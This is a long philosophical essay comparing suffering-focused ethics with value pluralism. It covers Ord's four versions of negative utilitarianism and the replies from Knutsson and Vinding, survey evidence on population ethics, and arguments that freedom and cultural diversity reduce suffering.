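# Reducing suffering and respecting freedom and diversity: one overriding aim or many values

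## The question and its terms

Many people want a world in which individuals are free to run their own lives, life is varied, and nobody suffers terribly. Moral and political philosophers disagree about how compatible these wishes are and which should give way when they conflict. Two bodies of work bear most directly on this disagreement. The first is suffering-focused ethics, which *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016) uses as an umbrella term for moral views that give primary or particular importance to preventing suffering. The second is value pluralism, the view that several things matter for their own sake and none reduces to another. Its best-known modern defender was the British philosopher Isaiah Berlin (1909–97). The two overlap, since most suffering-focused views, as the Center notes, also recognise other things that matter morally.

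### Three worlds

Three imaginary worlds illustrate the conflict. World A is empty. World B has 1,000 people who never suffer, because others arrange all their choices. World C has 1,000 people who choose freely, 10 of whom suffer agony at some point.

World A has no suffering, but it also has no life, so nobody there can be free. The people of World B are alive and untroubled, but they lack autonomy, the capacity and opportunity to direct one's own life. World C has both life and autonomy, but it also has the agony of the ten. Anyone ranking the three worlds has to decide how much value to place on what each one lacks.

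The example sets out the question but does not prove an answer, and it leaves open the possibility of a fourth world, in which 1,000 people choose freely and never undergo agony. It also makes the convenient assumption that the inhabitants of World B do not mind their lack of autonomy. Real people might be miserable there. As Ajantaival (2021) points out in *Positive roles of life and experience in suffering-focused ethics*, an unmet need for autonomy can by itself cause great suffering.

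World A also differs from the others in having no inhabitants who could miss anything. Comparing it with World B or World C is a task for population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different individuals, or different numbers of them, exist. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a traveller who can either fly to an empty planet and bring 1,000,000 happy beings into existence there, or fly to another planet and give 1,000 miserable beings the means to live happily. Many people would help the miserable beings, even though they are far fewer. That intuition concerns which task is more pressing. Someone who shares it may still believe that a million happy lives would make the universe better, and so that World A lacks something.

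A theory that ranks the three worlds is an axiology, a theory of which outcomes are better or worse. "World A is better than World C" is an axiological claim. "Someone ought to turn World C into World A" is a claim about how to act, and acting on it would mean killing 1,000 people. Knutsson and Vinding rely on this distinction in an introduction to suffering-focused ethics. They regard empty space as "unproblematic, flawless, and peaceful" and deny that adding anything could improve it, but they point out that a person can believe this and also hold that it is wrong to destroy anything. How a world becomes empty may matter even within axiology, since one can hold that destruction is bad for those destroyed.

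### One value or several

Value monism is the view that only one thing is good or bad for its own sake, and everything else matters through its effect on that thing. Hedonism is the standard example. Hedonists hold that only pleasure is good for its own sake, so they must explain the worth of friendship or knowledge by the pleasure it brings. Pluralists deny that any such reduction works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) gives the example of W. D. Ross, a twentieth-century moral philosopher who believed that people have several basic duties with no common feature that explains them all.

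The monism most relevant to the three wishes concerns suffering. Ajantaival adopts the working assumption that only suffering matters for its own sake, as something bad, and that other things have positive value only insofar as they tend to reduce it. On this assumption freedom has instrumental value, meaning that it is valuable for what it brings about or prevents, as a vaccine is valuable for the illness it prevents. Instrumental value can be large. Ajantaival gives the example of a painful learning experience that equips someone to prevent much greater pains. In most real situations, a monist about suffering can therefore defend freedom as firmly as a pluralist does. But in World B, where the loss of autonomy by stipulation hurts nobody, only the pluralist can still object to that loss on behalf of freedom.

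A theory that names only one value may not be monist, because a single word can cover several things. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, if "well-being" stands for pleasure, health and a sense of achievement together, then a theory on which only well-being matters is monist in name only. The same doubt applies to suffering. Grief, nausea and humiliation are all bad to undergo, but it takes an argument to show that they are bad in the same respect.

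A monist also need not advise people to think constantly about the one value. Philosophers distinguish a criterion of right action, which states what makes an act right, from a decision procedure, which is a way of choosing what to do. Someone who believes that the right act is the one with the best consequences may still recommend fixed rules, arguing that people who constantly calculate consequences tend to produce worse results.

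Berger (2015), in *Genuine Value Pluralism and the Foundations of Liberalism*, treats pluralism as the claim that values themselves are plural and that no single life can realise them all. This differs from the fact that people disagree about values. If pluralism is true, citizens who agreed about everything would still face conflicts between, say, mercy and justice. And two neighbours who disagree sharply about whether pleasure or duty is the only thing that matters are both monists. Pluralism also differs from relativism, the idea that all value systems are equally true. The political question of how far a government may restrict people's freedom to live by their values is separate too, since one can defend toleration without believing that values are plural.

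### Comparing values

If several things matter, people need a way to compare them or an account of why they cannot. Two values are incommensurable when no common scale measures both, though Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, warns that philosophers have used the word for "a jumble of loosely related ideas". The usual example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* attributes to the philosopher Joseph Raz, is a choice between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better. If the two were exactly equal, a slight improvement to the legal career, such as a little more pay, should make it the better choice. To many people it does not, so neither career appears to be better than the other, and they do not appear to be equal.

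One value has lexical priority over another when no amount of the second makes up for any loss of the first. Someone who gave preventing torture lexical priority over pleasure would not permit one act of torture in exchange for any number of pleasant holidays. The name comes from dictionary order, in which the second letters of two words matter only if their first letters match.

To show how the two ideas differ, let *s* be the amount of extreme suffering in a world and *f* the amount of freedom.

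- With a common scale there is some weight *w* such that the value of the world is *f* − *ws*. A large enough gain in freedom then makes up for any given amount of suffering.
- With lexical priority for suffering, the world with the smaller *s* is always better, and *f* matters only when two worlds have the same *s*.
- With incommensurable values there is no correct *w* and no fixed order of priority, so some pairs of worlds have no ranking at all.

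Philosophers use "incommensurability" in different ways. James Griffin counted strict priority, where one value always takes precedence over another, as a kind of incommensurability and called it "trumping". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin*, Berlin denied that any value has such priority over any other.

Some firm judgements are possible even when values have no common scale. A review of the political theorist William Galston's *Liberal Pluralism* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that one political arrangement may be better than another in some respects and worse in none. For example, the fourth world, in which 1,000 people choose freely and nobody undergoes agony, has less suffering than World C and no less freedom, so it ranks higher by all three of the methods above. Chang has questioned whether improvements of this type always make things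 better overall, since extra pleasure might unbalance a life that was already good. It is hard to see how that worry could apply to removing agony.

### Three senses of diversity

"Diversity" can mean a variety of values and ways of life, of individual lives and experiences, or of species. Ajantaival is right to discuss cultural diversity, ecosystems and variety of experience under separate headings, because a world can have one without the others. A rainforest without people has many species but no cultures. The planners of World B could give each of the 1,000 people a different occupation, diet and circle of friends, so that individual lives varied greatly even though everyone lived under one plan.

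The reasons for valuing diversity differ too. A pluralist may defend many ways of life by arguing that cultures have no overall ranking; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Isaiah Berlin* says that it is no better overall to be Portuguese than to be German. That argument has no bearing on whether people should preserve a species of parasite. Species diversity is also directly connected with suffering in a way that cultural diversity is not, because the ecosystems that sustain it contain, in Ajantaival's words, "a lot of neglected wild animal suffering".

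### Kinds of suffering

The word "suffering" covers sore feet as well as death under torture, and people who argue about its importance often have different parts of that range in mind. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes someone on a beach who decides that a swim is worth the pain of walking barefoot over hot sand. The pain is mild, and the person who chooses and bears it also gets the swim. Other pain is severe but meaningful to the person who bears it. The Center allows that people might try to endure even torture for loved ones or for their dearest goals.

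Knutsson and Vinding focus mainly on severe suffering that the victim does not accept. They distinguish two situations. In one, the victim actively rejects the suffering, finding it unbearable or judging that nothing could make up for it. In the other, the victim does not approve of it and may be unable to form a judgement, as with many animals or a person in extreme distress. Vinding (2020), in *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, urges readers to test their views against real cases of this kind instead of philosophising at a distance.

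Much of the dispute depends on which kind of suffering is meant. Negative utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that leaves the least total suffering. The philosopher Thomas Hurka, whom Knutsson and Vinding quote, objects that this view implies we should bring about nothing at all rather than a world of billions of ecstatically happy people in which one person has a brief toothache. This is a serious objection to any view on which every discomfort counts and no happiness can make up for it. It does not apply to a view that gives strict priority only to extreme, unwanted suffering, but a defender of that view has to say where extreme suffering begins.

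World C is at the extreme end. If its ten sufferers were mountaineers who had knowingly accepted the risk of frostbite, most people would find their pain much less troubling, and sparing them might mean overruling their own choice. The example is hard because the ten did not agree to their agony and because the benefits of freedom go largely to the other 990. The Center isolates this second feature by varying its beach story so that a computer creates some painful hot-sand experiences and many more happy swimming experiences, with no memory or anticipation connecting them. The experiences are the same as before, but it is much less obvious that the swimming makes the pain worthwhile.

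### Four answers

The choice between one value and several also matters in practice, because people build institutions and machines to pursue aims. Giving an institution or an AI system a single objective means ranking every action or outcome open to it by one measure of success. For example, a health service whose only objective was to minimise patients' pain would have a reason to ask for their consent only if asking reduced pain.

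Philosophers have given four main answers to the question of what should give way when reducing suffering conflicts with respecting freedom and diversity. One is that preventing suffering comes first, and other aims may guide action only when they do not interfere with it. Another is that freedom and diversity deserve protection because they reduce suffering. Pluralists in Berlin's tradition hold that freedom, diversity and the relief of suffering each matter for their own sake and cannot be measured on a common scale, so people must judge conflicts case by case. Defenders of rights argue for side constraints, which are limits on how anyone may be treated that hold even when breaking them would produce a better outcome, such as less suffering.

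A person can accept more than one of these. Knutsson and Vinding describe moral views that centre on a duty to minimise suffering but also include rights that protect life and autonomy. Berlin opposed fixed rankings, but he also wrote that "the first public obligation is to avoid extremes of suffering".

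## Reducing suffering as the overriding aim

Philosophers who give priority to reducing suffering usually start from what the worst suffering is like. Knutsson (2023), in an essay about his own moral view, mentions mutilation, torture murders and sexual violence against children, and argues that most people cannot grasp such experiences. He writes that he has felt regret and self-blame but has no idea what they were like for a father who backed his truck over his own child. People who underestimate agony will probably care too little about preventing it. Knutsson accepts that he might be equally ignorant about great happiness, though he has been in the kinds of situations people tend to call the best of their lives.

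Knowing how bad agony is does not settle whether preventing it should come before everything else. Suffering-focused writers have several arguments that it should.

### The case for priority

One argument appeals to urgency:

1. A being in agony has a problem and needs help.
2. If an untroubled person could be happier, or a happy person could exist but does not, nobody has a problem.
3. People should solve problems before they create benefits that nobody misses.
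4. So preventing agony comes before creating happiness.

The traveller's choice between two planets supports this conclusion, since many people would help the miserable beings first. The Center on Long-Term Risk adds a case in which 1,000 beings can stay happy only if 1,000,000 new and miserable beings come into existence. Most people would rather let the 1,000 become miserable. They seem to care about possible misery as much as actual misery, but less about possible happiness than actual happiness.

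A classical utilitarian, who wants the greatest total of happiness minus suffering, rejects the second premise. On this view, happiness that never comes about is a loss even if nobody is there to miss it. In *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Vinding (2022) recalls that he used to be a classical utilitarian and considered the absence of sentient beings tragic. The argument from urgency gives someone who still feels that way little reason to change their mind, because it assumes what they deny.

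Another argument concerns compensation between different beings:

1. Some suffering is so bad that those undergoing it would not agree to continue for any reward.
2. When the reward goes to somebody else, the sufferer does not even benefit later.
3. In judging whether such suffering is worthwhile, other people should side with the sufferer.
4. So no amount of pleasure for others makes up for it.

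To test the first premise, the Center on Long-Term Risk offers a choice between dying painlessly now and a week of the worst possible torture followed by forty years of bliss in a perfect virtual world. Some people would accept the torture. The Center replies that they are choosing for themselves, perhaps out of a taste for adventure, and that their reasons may not apply to decisions about other people. Vinding defends the third premise in his 2020 book, where he asks readers to sympathise with those who find their suffering "unoutweighable by any positive good". Knutsson agrees and thinks it morally appropriate not to imply that such people are wrong.

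The third premise is the weakest. The Center concedes that the same person might look back after a few years of bliss and judge the torture worthwhile, and that no objective standpoint settles which judgement counts. People in agony also want things that nobody thinks they are right to want. The Center quotes a speech from George Orwell's *1984* about pressures that no one can withstand. Just after that speech, Winston Smith begs his torturers to torture Julia, the woman he loves, instead of him. Readers can feel the horror of his situation without accepting his judgement of what would be worth doing to end it. A defender can reply that refusing one's own torture deserves more respect than volunteering someone else's. But then the argument depends on consent, the usual concern of people who believe in rights, as well as on how bad agony feels.

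The most radical argument holds that happiness is simply the absence of disturbance. Lukas Gloor developed it under the name "tranquilism":

1. An experience falls short only if the being who has it wants it to be different.
2. In deep contentment, such as meditation or complete absorption in a task, a being wants nothing about its experience to be different.
3. So intense pleasure is no better in itself than deep contentment.

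If this is right, pleasure matters because it removes boredom, craving and other discomforts. Knutsson similarly thinks that every difference in how good people feel is a difference in how much is bothering them, so there is no need to suppose that positive experiences exist.

The Center on Long-Term Risk illustrates the idea with 1,000 Buddhist monks meditating in perfect contentment. Their temple will collapse in ten minutes and kill them all. You can't prevent this, but you can release a drug that will make their last minutes euphoric. The Center expects readers to feel roughly indifferent, whereas nobody would be indifferent to turning the mild suffering of 1,000 people into agony. But it allows that releasing the drug "seems like a nice thing to do". If releasing it is even slightly better, contentment is not the best possible state, and the example only supports giving extra happiness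 very little weight. The Center also admits that tranquilism models the impulsive side of human nature and leaves out people's long-term goals. Somebody who wants to write a novel or bring up a child would find a life spent half-asleep but untroubled badly lacking, and such goals are a large part of why people want freedom.

### Four ranking rules

These arguments support giving different degrees of priority to reducing suffering. In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), the philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes four versions of negative utilitarianism. Let *S* be the total suffering in an outcome and *H* its total happiness. Ord uses "happiness" for anything that might have positive value, so a reader who values freedom and diversity for their own sake can count them under *H*.

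- **Strict negative utilitarianism**, which Ord calls "absolute": the outcome with the smaller *S* is better, and outcomes with the same *S* are equally good.
- **Lexical**: the outcome with the smaller *S* is better. If *S* is the same, the outcome with the larger *H* is better.
- **Lexical with a threshold**: divide suffering into extreme suffering *E* and milder suffering *M*. The outcome with the smaller *E* is better. If *E* is the same, the outcome with the larger *H* − *M* is better.
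- **Weighted**, which Ord calls "weak": the outcome with the larger *H* − *kS* is better, where *k* is greater than 1. Setting *k* at exactly 1 gives classical utilitarianism.

The threshold can also be a total amount of suffering rather than an intensity, and people who hold the view can treat milder suffering in other ways.

Two outcomes, Calm and Lively, show how the rules differ. Calm has 10 units of happiness and no suffering. Lively has 100 units of happiness and some suffering, which varies by row. The table shows which outcome is better under each rule, with *k* set at 3.

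| Suffering in Lively | Strict | Lexical | Threshold | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Equal | Lively | Lively | Lively |
| 10 units, mild | Calm | Calm | Lively | Lively |
| 20 units, extreme | Calm | Calm | Calm | Lively |
| 40 units, extreme | Calm | Calm | Calm | Calm |

In the third row, for example, the weighted rule gives Lively a score of 100 − (3 × 20) = 40, which is higher than Calm's 10. With 40 units of extreme suffering, Lively's score falls to −20. A classical utilitarian would prefer Lively in every row.

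All four versions resemble views defended in published work. According to Vinding's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* (Center for Reducing Suffering, 2022), Gloor and Ajantaival defend theories of value close to the strict version. Clark Wolf has defended a lexical version for choices about population. Vinding's 2020 book defends a threshold version, and Jamie Mayerfeld's *Suffering and Moral Responsibility* (1999) defends a weighted one.

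### Priority without utilitarianism

Each of these rules ranks outcomes. It becomes a form of negative utilitarianism only when combined with the claim that the right act is always the one with the best outcome, which many suffering-focused writers reject. Vinding points out that he, Wolf and Mayerfeld all combine priority for suffering with other values, which would forbid destroying the world to end suffering. The pluralist W. D. Ross also thought suffering and happiness were not symmetrical.

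In his 2023 essay, Knutsson describes the prevention of extreme suffering as the most important priority, but "not a principle that simply overrides everything else". This separates him from strict negative utilitarians, although he believes that nothing has positive value in itself and that an empty world is the best possible world. He also thinks people should be honest and considerate, and he regards these demands as no less fundamental than any others in morality. On his view, a deceitful act can therefore be wrong even when it has the best results. He rejects a fixed order of priority for conflicting considerations and says that the balance depends on the situation.

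Knutsson also believes that several things besides suffering are bad in themselves, including humiliation, ruined life projects and confinement. Confining someone would therefore be bad on his view even if the prisoner did not suffer. His list does not include variety, and he could add it only by counting uniformity as bad, because he does not think that anything is good in itself.

Knutsson doubts that anyone needs an overarching theory, even one that combines principles from several traditions, and he writes about how people should be rather than which rights they have, so it would be misleading to call his view a complete pluralist theory. He thinks a view without a central principle has the advantage of avoiding the implausible implications such principles tend to have. But it also gives less guidance in hard cases. On Knutsson's view, someone who can prevent agony only by deceiving a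 friend must make a judgement, knowing that both the agony and the deceit matter.

### Ord's objections and the replies

Ord begins with the strict version. He imagines a utopia full of love and joy, without suffering, that is about to lose almost all its happiness. Its inhabitants still will not suffer, but their only pleasures will be mild ones, muzak and potatoes. A strict negative utilitarian has no reason to prevent the change. Ord considers this "devastatingly callous" and thinks anyone tempted by the strict version should at least let happiness break ties.

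Vinding replies that the story makes readers imagine disappointment, even though it stipulates that there is none. Words such as "threat" and "loss" suggest that somebody is getting hurt. He proposes starting from an empty world and choosing whether to create blissful beings or perfectly untroubled ones. In that case, he thinks, choosing the untroubled beings is not clearly a mistake, and Buddhists and Epicureans have long held that life gets no better than untroubled contentment. This framing is fairer, but many people will still prefer bliss, and an Epicurean account of happiness will not persuade those who do not already share it.

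Ord argues against the lexical version by adding a rose thorn to the utopia. One inhabitant pricks her thumb and finds that the scent of the rose more than makes up for it. A lexical view would require reducing everyone to muzak and potatoes if that were the only way to prevent the prick. Vinding answers that the painful moment has a real victim and that the pleasure belongs to other moments. He also reverses the story. If everyone were already content, he argues, few people would want to disturb them with a small pain and a large dose of bliss that nobody had asked for. This shows that the starting point affects intuitions, but the original verdict remains just as hard to accept, because the woman herself thinks the rose was worth the prick. A threshold avoids this problem because mild pains no longer take priority over happiness.

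Ord therefore tries to show that a threshold requires a strange jump in value. He imagines a million people in agony and a long series of pains, from that agony down to a pinprick, in which each pain is barely milder than the one before. If no pain in the series is infinitely worse than the next, agony is only finitely many times worse than a pinprick. With 100 steps, each making things at most ten times worse, it is at most 10^100 times worse. A million pinpricks are also only finitely many times worse than one. Holders of a threshold view grant that some happiness, perhaps a happy year, can outweigh one pinprick. If more happiness can always add more value, then some amount of happiness outweighs the agony of the million. Ord argues that anyone who denies this must believe either that a barely noticeable increase in pain or a single extra pinprick can make things infinitely worse, or that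 at some point no amount of further happiness can add even a tiny amount of value.

Knutsson (2016) replies that one can hold that some suffering is worse than any number of pinpricks without calling it "infinitely" worse. Vinding similarly objects that Ord represents values as real numbers and adds them up, which is what holders of lexical views dispute. They are right about this, but the argument does not need numbers. Suppose that for any group in pain, some larger group in barely milder pain would be worse off overall. Repeating this step enough times leads to the conclusion that a vast number of pinpricks is worse than a million people in agony. To avoid this, a defender of the threshold must say that at least one step fails or that "worse than" does not carry over from one step to the next.

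Knutsson's comparison with baldness is a better answer. No single hair makes the difference between bald and not bald, yet some people are clearly bald. Agony and mild pain could likewise differ in kind without an exact boundary. In later work, Knutsson develops the related idea that a statement such as "a is better than b" can be true to a degree. This removes the sharp jump from the theory, but a hospital that had to decide which patients' pain took strict priority would still need to draw a line.

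Knutsson also suggests that the value of happiness may have a ceiling. If all the happiness in the world could never be worth more than 1 million units, it could outweigh suffering that is 500,000 units bad, but never suffering that is 2 million units bad. This version needs no jump between similar pains. However, if small pains add up without limit, no amount of happiness could outweigh 2 million pinpricks of one unit each. The threshold was meant to make only extreme suffering impossible to outweigh.

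The weighted version has no threshold to defend, but Ord doubts that it makes sense. Saying that suffering matters three times as much as happiness requires a common unit. If that unit is moral importance, a unit of suffering matters exactly as much as a unit of happiness by definition. Knutsson and Vinding reply that the unit could be felt intensity. Mayerfeld, for instance, believes people can judge intuitively when a certain suffering is about as great as a certain happiness. This reply seems right, and classical utilitarians cannot easily object to it, because they too need a common unit to say that suffering and happiness matter equally.

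The unit could also be the effect on a person's well-being, which leads to the objection Ord considers strongest. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering for 10 units of happiness. Everyone would gain, but with *k* at 3 the trade scores 10 − 15 = −5, so it would be right to prevent it. Ord thinks people make such trades constantly, such as when they go to the gym, sprint for a bus to reach the theatre on time or stay to the end of a film when they are hungry.

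Knutsson doubts that these are trades of suffering for happiness. Exercise prevents ill health, leaving a film early would probably cause disappointment or frustration, and a short sprint may not be suffering. He describes a cleaner case in which someone lets a medical company make him ill briefly and spends the fee on champagne instead of a decent sparkling wine. If a suffering-focused view implies that this is imprudent, he finds the implication reasonable.

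Knutsson points out that suffering may be worse for the person who has it than equally intense happiness is good for that person. If so, the trade does not benefit everyone. This makes the weighted view consistent, but it means that people who gladly accept the trade are mistaken about their own good. Knutsson and Vinding both say that in practice it is usually best to let people choose for themselves, and Vinding warns that policing their choices would have far worse consequences. They therefore defend freedom here by its effects, which will not satisfy anyone who values it for its own sake. Vinding notes that classical utilitarians have the same difficulty, because their theory would sometimes require people to undergo intense suffering they had refused, for the sake of greater pleasure.

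The practical disagreement is smaller than these examples suggest. Ord finds it "perfectly reasonable" to think that relieving suffering is often more effective than promoting happiness, and he expects almost all classical utilitarians to agree.

### How people weigh suffering against happiness

Both sides rely on claims they expect readers to find obvious, and surveys can test some of those expectations. The main evidence comes from *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022), which reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants. The American samples described here were recruited online.

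In an experiment with 474 participants, the first of two groups imagined a world of 1,000 people. Some were always extremely happy, with a feeling like falling in love, and the rest were always extremely unhappy, with a feeling like being tortured. Participants in this group said what percentage would have to be happy for it to be better that the world existed than that it didn't. The average answer was about 76 per cent, or roughly three happy people for each unhappy one. The second group said how much of each person's life would have to be happy, and their average answer was almost the same, at 75 per cent. No percentage below 100 would be enough on a strict or lexical view, nor on a threshold view if torture lies above the threshold. The average answer therefore fits a weighted view best.

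Perhaps participants thought that torture was more intense than falling in love. To test this, Caviola and colleagues told another 278 people that the happiness and suffering were mild and exactly equal in intensity, and that an hour of each would cancel out for the people concerned. The average requirement fell to 62 per cent for populations and 60 per cent for lives, which corresponds to a *k* of about 1.5 or 1.6. But the most common answer was 51 per cent, and 37 per cent of participants answered 50 or 51, as a classical utilitarian would.

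The wording may also have affected the answers. Stijn Bruers, one of two experts who evaluated the study for The Unjournal, suggests asking how many people would have to be unhappy for the world to be negative overall, according to Reinstein's summary of the evaluations. If participants again answered 62 per cent, they would be treating happiness and suffering alike and merely hesitating to call a mixed world good or bad.

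Other results from the same project support his suspicion. Caviola and colleagues asked 369 people how much better or worse one additional person would make a world, on a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better). Adding an extremely happy person to an empty world scored 5.64 on average and adding an extremely unhappy person scored 2.38, almost equally far from the midpoint of 4. Adding a neutral person scored only 4.25. The happy person's score is a problem for Vinding's reply about the utopia, because these participants started from an empty world, as he recommends, and still thought that happiness improved it. He could answer that a neutral life, which feels neither good nor bad, is not the same as perfect contentment.

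The asymmetry returned when a further 789 participants compared whole civilisations that differed only in size. They preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000, but they slightly preferred 1 billion happy people to 10 billion. When the people were unhappy, participants always preferred the smaller number, and more strongly as the numbers grew. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* uses this pattern to argue that ordinary views favour avoiding futures with vast numbers of miserable beings. The pattern resembles Knutsson's idea of a ceiling on the value of happiness. However, some participants said they worried about overcrowding, although the instructions had ruled it out.

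There is little later work on the subject, and Reinstein found no follow-up studies when he searched for them. *Is There a Predominance of Suffering?* applies the survey's asymmetry to the life evaluations in the World Happiness Report and calculates a negative total for the world. This calculation relies heavily on the survey, even though the implied weight ranged from about 1.5 to 3 depending on the question, and the participants were judging imaginary populations, not their own lives or their neighbours'.

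Even a much better survey could not show that the majority is right. A commenter on *The psychology of population ethics*, an online discussion of the research, observed that the average participant's views look inconsistent. Participants thought that adding suffering people could improve a miserable world if it raised average welfare. When prompted to reflect, though, they moved towards counting total welfare, Caviola and colleagues found. Surveys still have some relevance here. Knutsson admits that direct arguments for any moral view, including his own, soon come down to what people find reasonable. If so, it matters that many people do not share the intuitions that strict and lexical views depend on.

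The evidence closest to those stricter views comes from a pilot study by the psychologists Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman, which Caviola and colleagues describe. It had only 14 participants, who imagined a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and ten others a minute of equally intense pleasure. Everyone refused to press it, and all but one said that no number of beneficiaries would be enough. In a version where only one other person received the pleasure, the least anyone demanded was 800 minutes of it. The participants may have believed that no amount of pleasure outweighs another person's intense pain or, since they had to imagine causing the pain themselves, that it is wrong to hurt one person to please others.

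## Freedom and diversity as means of reducing suffering

Ajantaival argues that a government that gave strict priority to reducing suffering would fail by its own standard if it ran people's lives for them, because overriding people's choices tends to cause more suffering than it prevents. Someone who believes that only suffering matters for its own sake should therefore protect autonomy and cultural diversity. This argument addresses the worry that a government might feel entitled to override people's choices if it believed that no amount of liberty could make up for agony.

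Evidence can show whether free people suffer less, but no survey can settle whether that would be the right reason to respect their freedom.

### How autonomy reduces suffering

Most people need choice and predictability in their lives, and suffer without them. In *Reasoned Politics*, Vinding (2022) gives the extreme example of North Korean concentration camps. The prisoners probably suffer intensely even when nobody is torturing them, because they control nothing and fear what will happen next. Outside the camps, people miss friends and relatives who have disappeared, and fear that the guards will come for them too.

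People also tend to manage their own affairs better than anyone else would. Most already try to avoid intense suffering, and they know things about their lives that officials do not. An official who assigned jobs to a million people would have to find out what each of them could not bear, whereas people who choose their own jobs can leave those they cannot bear. Ajantaival accepts that some will choose badly, arguing that letting people make mistakes is often less harmful than the alternatives.

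Officials may not try to get it right. When powerful people claim to know better and then become corrupt, the rest of the population usually suffers. This is why Ajantaival values the freedom to organise and protest as well as the freedom to run one's own life. Vinding mentions engineers who want to warn the public about a new technology, and activists who report cruelty in animal industries. If a government silences them, others may never hear about suffering they could have prevented. Vinding also regards totalitarian rule as one of the main risk factors for suffering on a vast scale in the future.

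Coercion also provokes what psychologists call "reactance", an unpleasant state people enter when they feel that someone is restricting their choices. It often makes them resist. Vinding warns that a political movement devoted to reducing suffering would damage its own cause by opposing other people's liberties, since some people might adopt harmful values out of spite. Such a movement also has a selfish reason to defend free speech, because its views are unusual and censors might well target them.

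Forcing people to do what is good for them may also spoil the benefit. In *Hybrid Wellbeing and the Value of Freedom*, Intropi develops an argument by the philosopher Serena Olsaretti. Its premise is that an activity improves someone's life only if it is objectively good and the person endorses it. A person who swims in a lake to escape severe punishment probably does not endorse the swim. In Intropi's own example, a flight attendant would happily exercise twice a week for her health, but she exercises more because her airline would take her off flights if she gained weight. The threat gives her a worse reason to do something she already valued.

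This argument works better for well-being than for suffering. A painkiller relieves a resentful patient's pain about as well as a grateful one's. So someone who cares only about suffering can use Olsaretti's point about motivation only where resentment makes people suffer or stops the treatment from working.

None of these mechanisms supports unlimited freedom. Ajantaival accepts restrictions on people with a reduced capacity for informed choice, and on people who would severely harm others, but prefers measures against specific harmful acts to general limits on speech or movement. Rulers have found general exceptions too easy to abuse. Vinding adds that some restrictions protect freedom itself. If a foreign army threatened to enslave a whole society, conscription and taxes might be the only way to stop it.

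Calling freedom "merely instrumental" can make its value sound smaller than it is, partly because the benefits are hard to see. It is fairly easy to see what a hammer is useful for, but nobody can add up everything that a norm of nonviolence achieves, because most of its benefit lies in what it prevents. Ajantaival therefore recommends treating widely held values as reliable rules of thumb until they conflict or run into unusual cases.

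### Cultures as sources of remedies

The case for cultural diversity is similar. Buddhists and Jains were investigating how to reduce suffering thousands of years before modern medicine, and scientists have only recently begun to study the benefits of compassion and non-attachment. Ajantaival thinks other traditions may contain remedies that outsiders have neglected. People from different cultures can also notice each other's mistakes. For example, psychologists have recruited most of their participants from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, so their theories may not hold elsewhere.

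Vinding describes an experiment in which players decide how much to contribute to a common pool that benefits their whole group. When the experimenters allowed players to punish one another, cooperation increased in some societies, particularly Western ones, because players punished those who contributed little. In other societies cooperation fell sharply, because players who had been punished took revenge on the generous ones. Someone who had seen only the Western results might have recommended a rule that does harm elsewhere.

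That is a good reason to adapt policies to existing cultures, but a weaker reason to want many cultures, because a single set of rules might suit everybody if they shared one culture. A better reason for wanting many cultures is that people cannot learn from ways of life that nobody has tried. John Stuart Mill called such trials "experiments in living", and Vinding cites them in defence of liberty.

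Old customs can also be useful without anyone knowing why. Vinding gives the example of traditional methods of preparing food, some of which people had to follow exactly because skipping a step could be lethal. These methods developed over many generations without any one person designing them, and a reformer who abolished a puzzling step might have discovered its purpose only after people were harmed.

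But the need for diversity declines as people learn. Vinding compares social scientists to a chemist who works out why a traditional method is safe and can then improve on it. Social scientists might eventually identify what is useful in religious institutions, keep that and abandon the rest. Similarly, a small community might record all its remedies and customs, and its grandchildren might be content to adopt their neighbours' language and habits. Someone who values cultures only for their remedies would have little reason to regret the change, except that the records may have missed something or the neighbours may need critics. Someone who thinks losing a way of life is bad in itself will find this reasoning inadequate.

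A purely suffering-focused view also supports variety in individual lives and experiences only insofar as it helps reduce suffering. People with a wide range of experience understand more of what others need, and Ajantaival suggests that even reading novels may help. On this view, though, endless learning for its own sake has no value, and at some point people should apply what they have learned.

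### Do people in freer societies suffer less?

The best-known claim about freedom and suffering comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no functioning democracy has ever had a famine. Journalists report food shortages early, and politicians who ignore them expect to lose the next election. India has had no major famine since independence in 1947. In China, tens of millions of people died in the famine of 1958–61, when the government faced neither a free press nor an opposition.

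Sen also provided the main evidence on the other side. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), he and the economist Jean Drèze pointed out that chronic hunger persisted in democratic India and that ordinary death rates there stayed well above China's, which had fallen a great deal under one-party rule. They estimated that this difference caused more deaths in India about every eight years than the whole famine had caused in China. Elections and newspapers seem to work best against sudden disasters that make headlines, and less well against long-term problems that don't, such as children being slightly underfed for years.

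More recent work suggests that democracy can help with less dramatic problems too. In a 2019 *Lancet* study of 170 countries, Thomas Bollyky and colleagues found that life expectancy at age 15, excluding deaths from HIV, had improved by about 3 per cent on average ten years after countries became democratic. Following countries over time is better than comparing them at a single point, because it removes the effect of differences that do not change. But a country that holds its first free elections may also have just ended a war or begun to receive more foreign aid, either of which could raise life expectancy. Death rates are also an imperfect guide to suffering, since a long illness may involve much more of it than a sudden death.

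Vinding relies mainly on simpler comparisons. Norway, Finland, Denmark, Sweden and the Netherlands had the freest press in the world in 2020, according to Reporters Without Borders, and all five were in the top seven of a ranking for respect for human rights. North Korea, Venezuela, Libya, Sudan and Eritrea had the least economic freedom and were among the worst violators of human rights. The correlation was stronger for civil and political liberties than for economic freedom.

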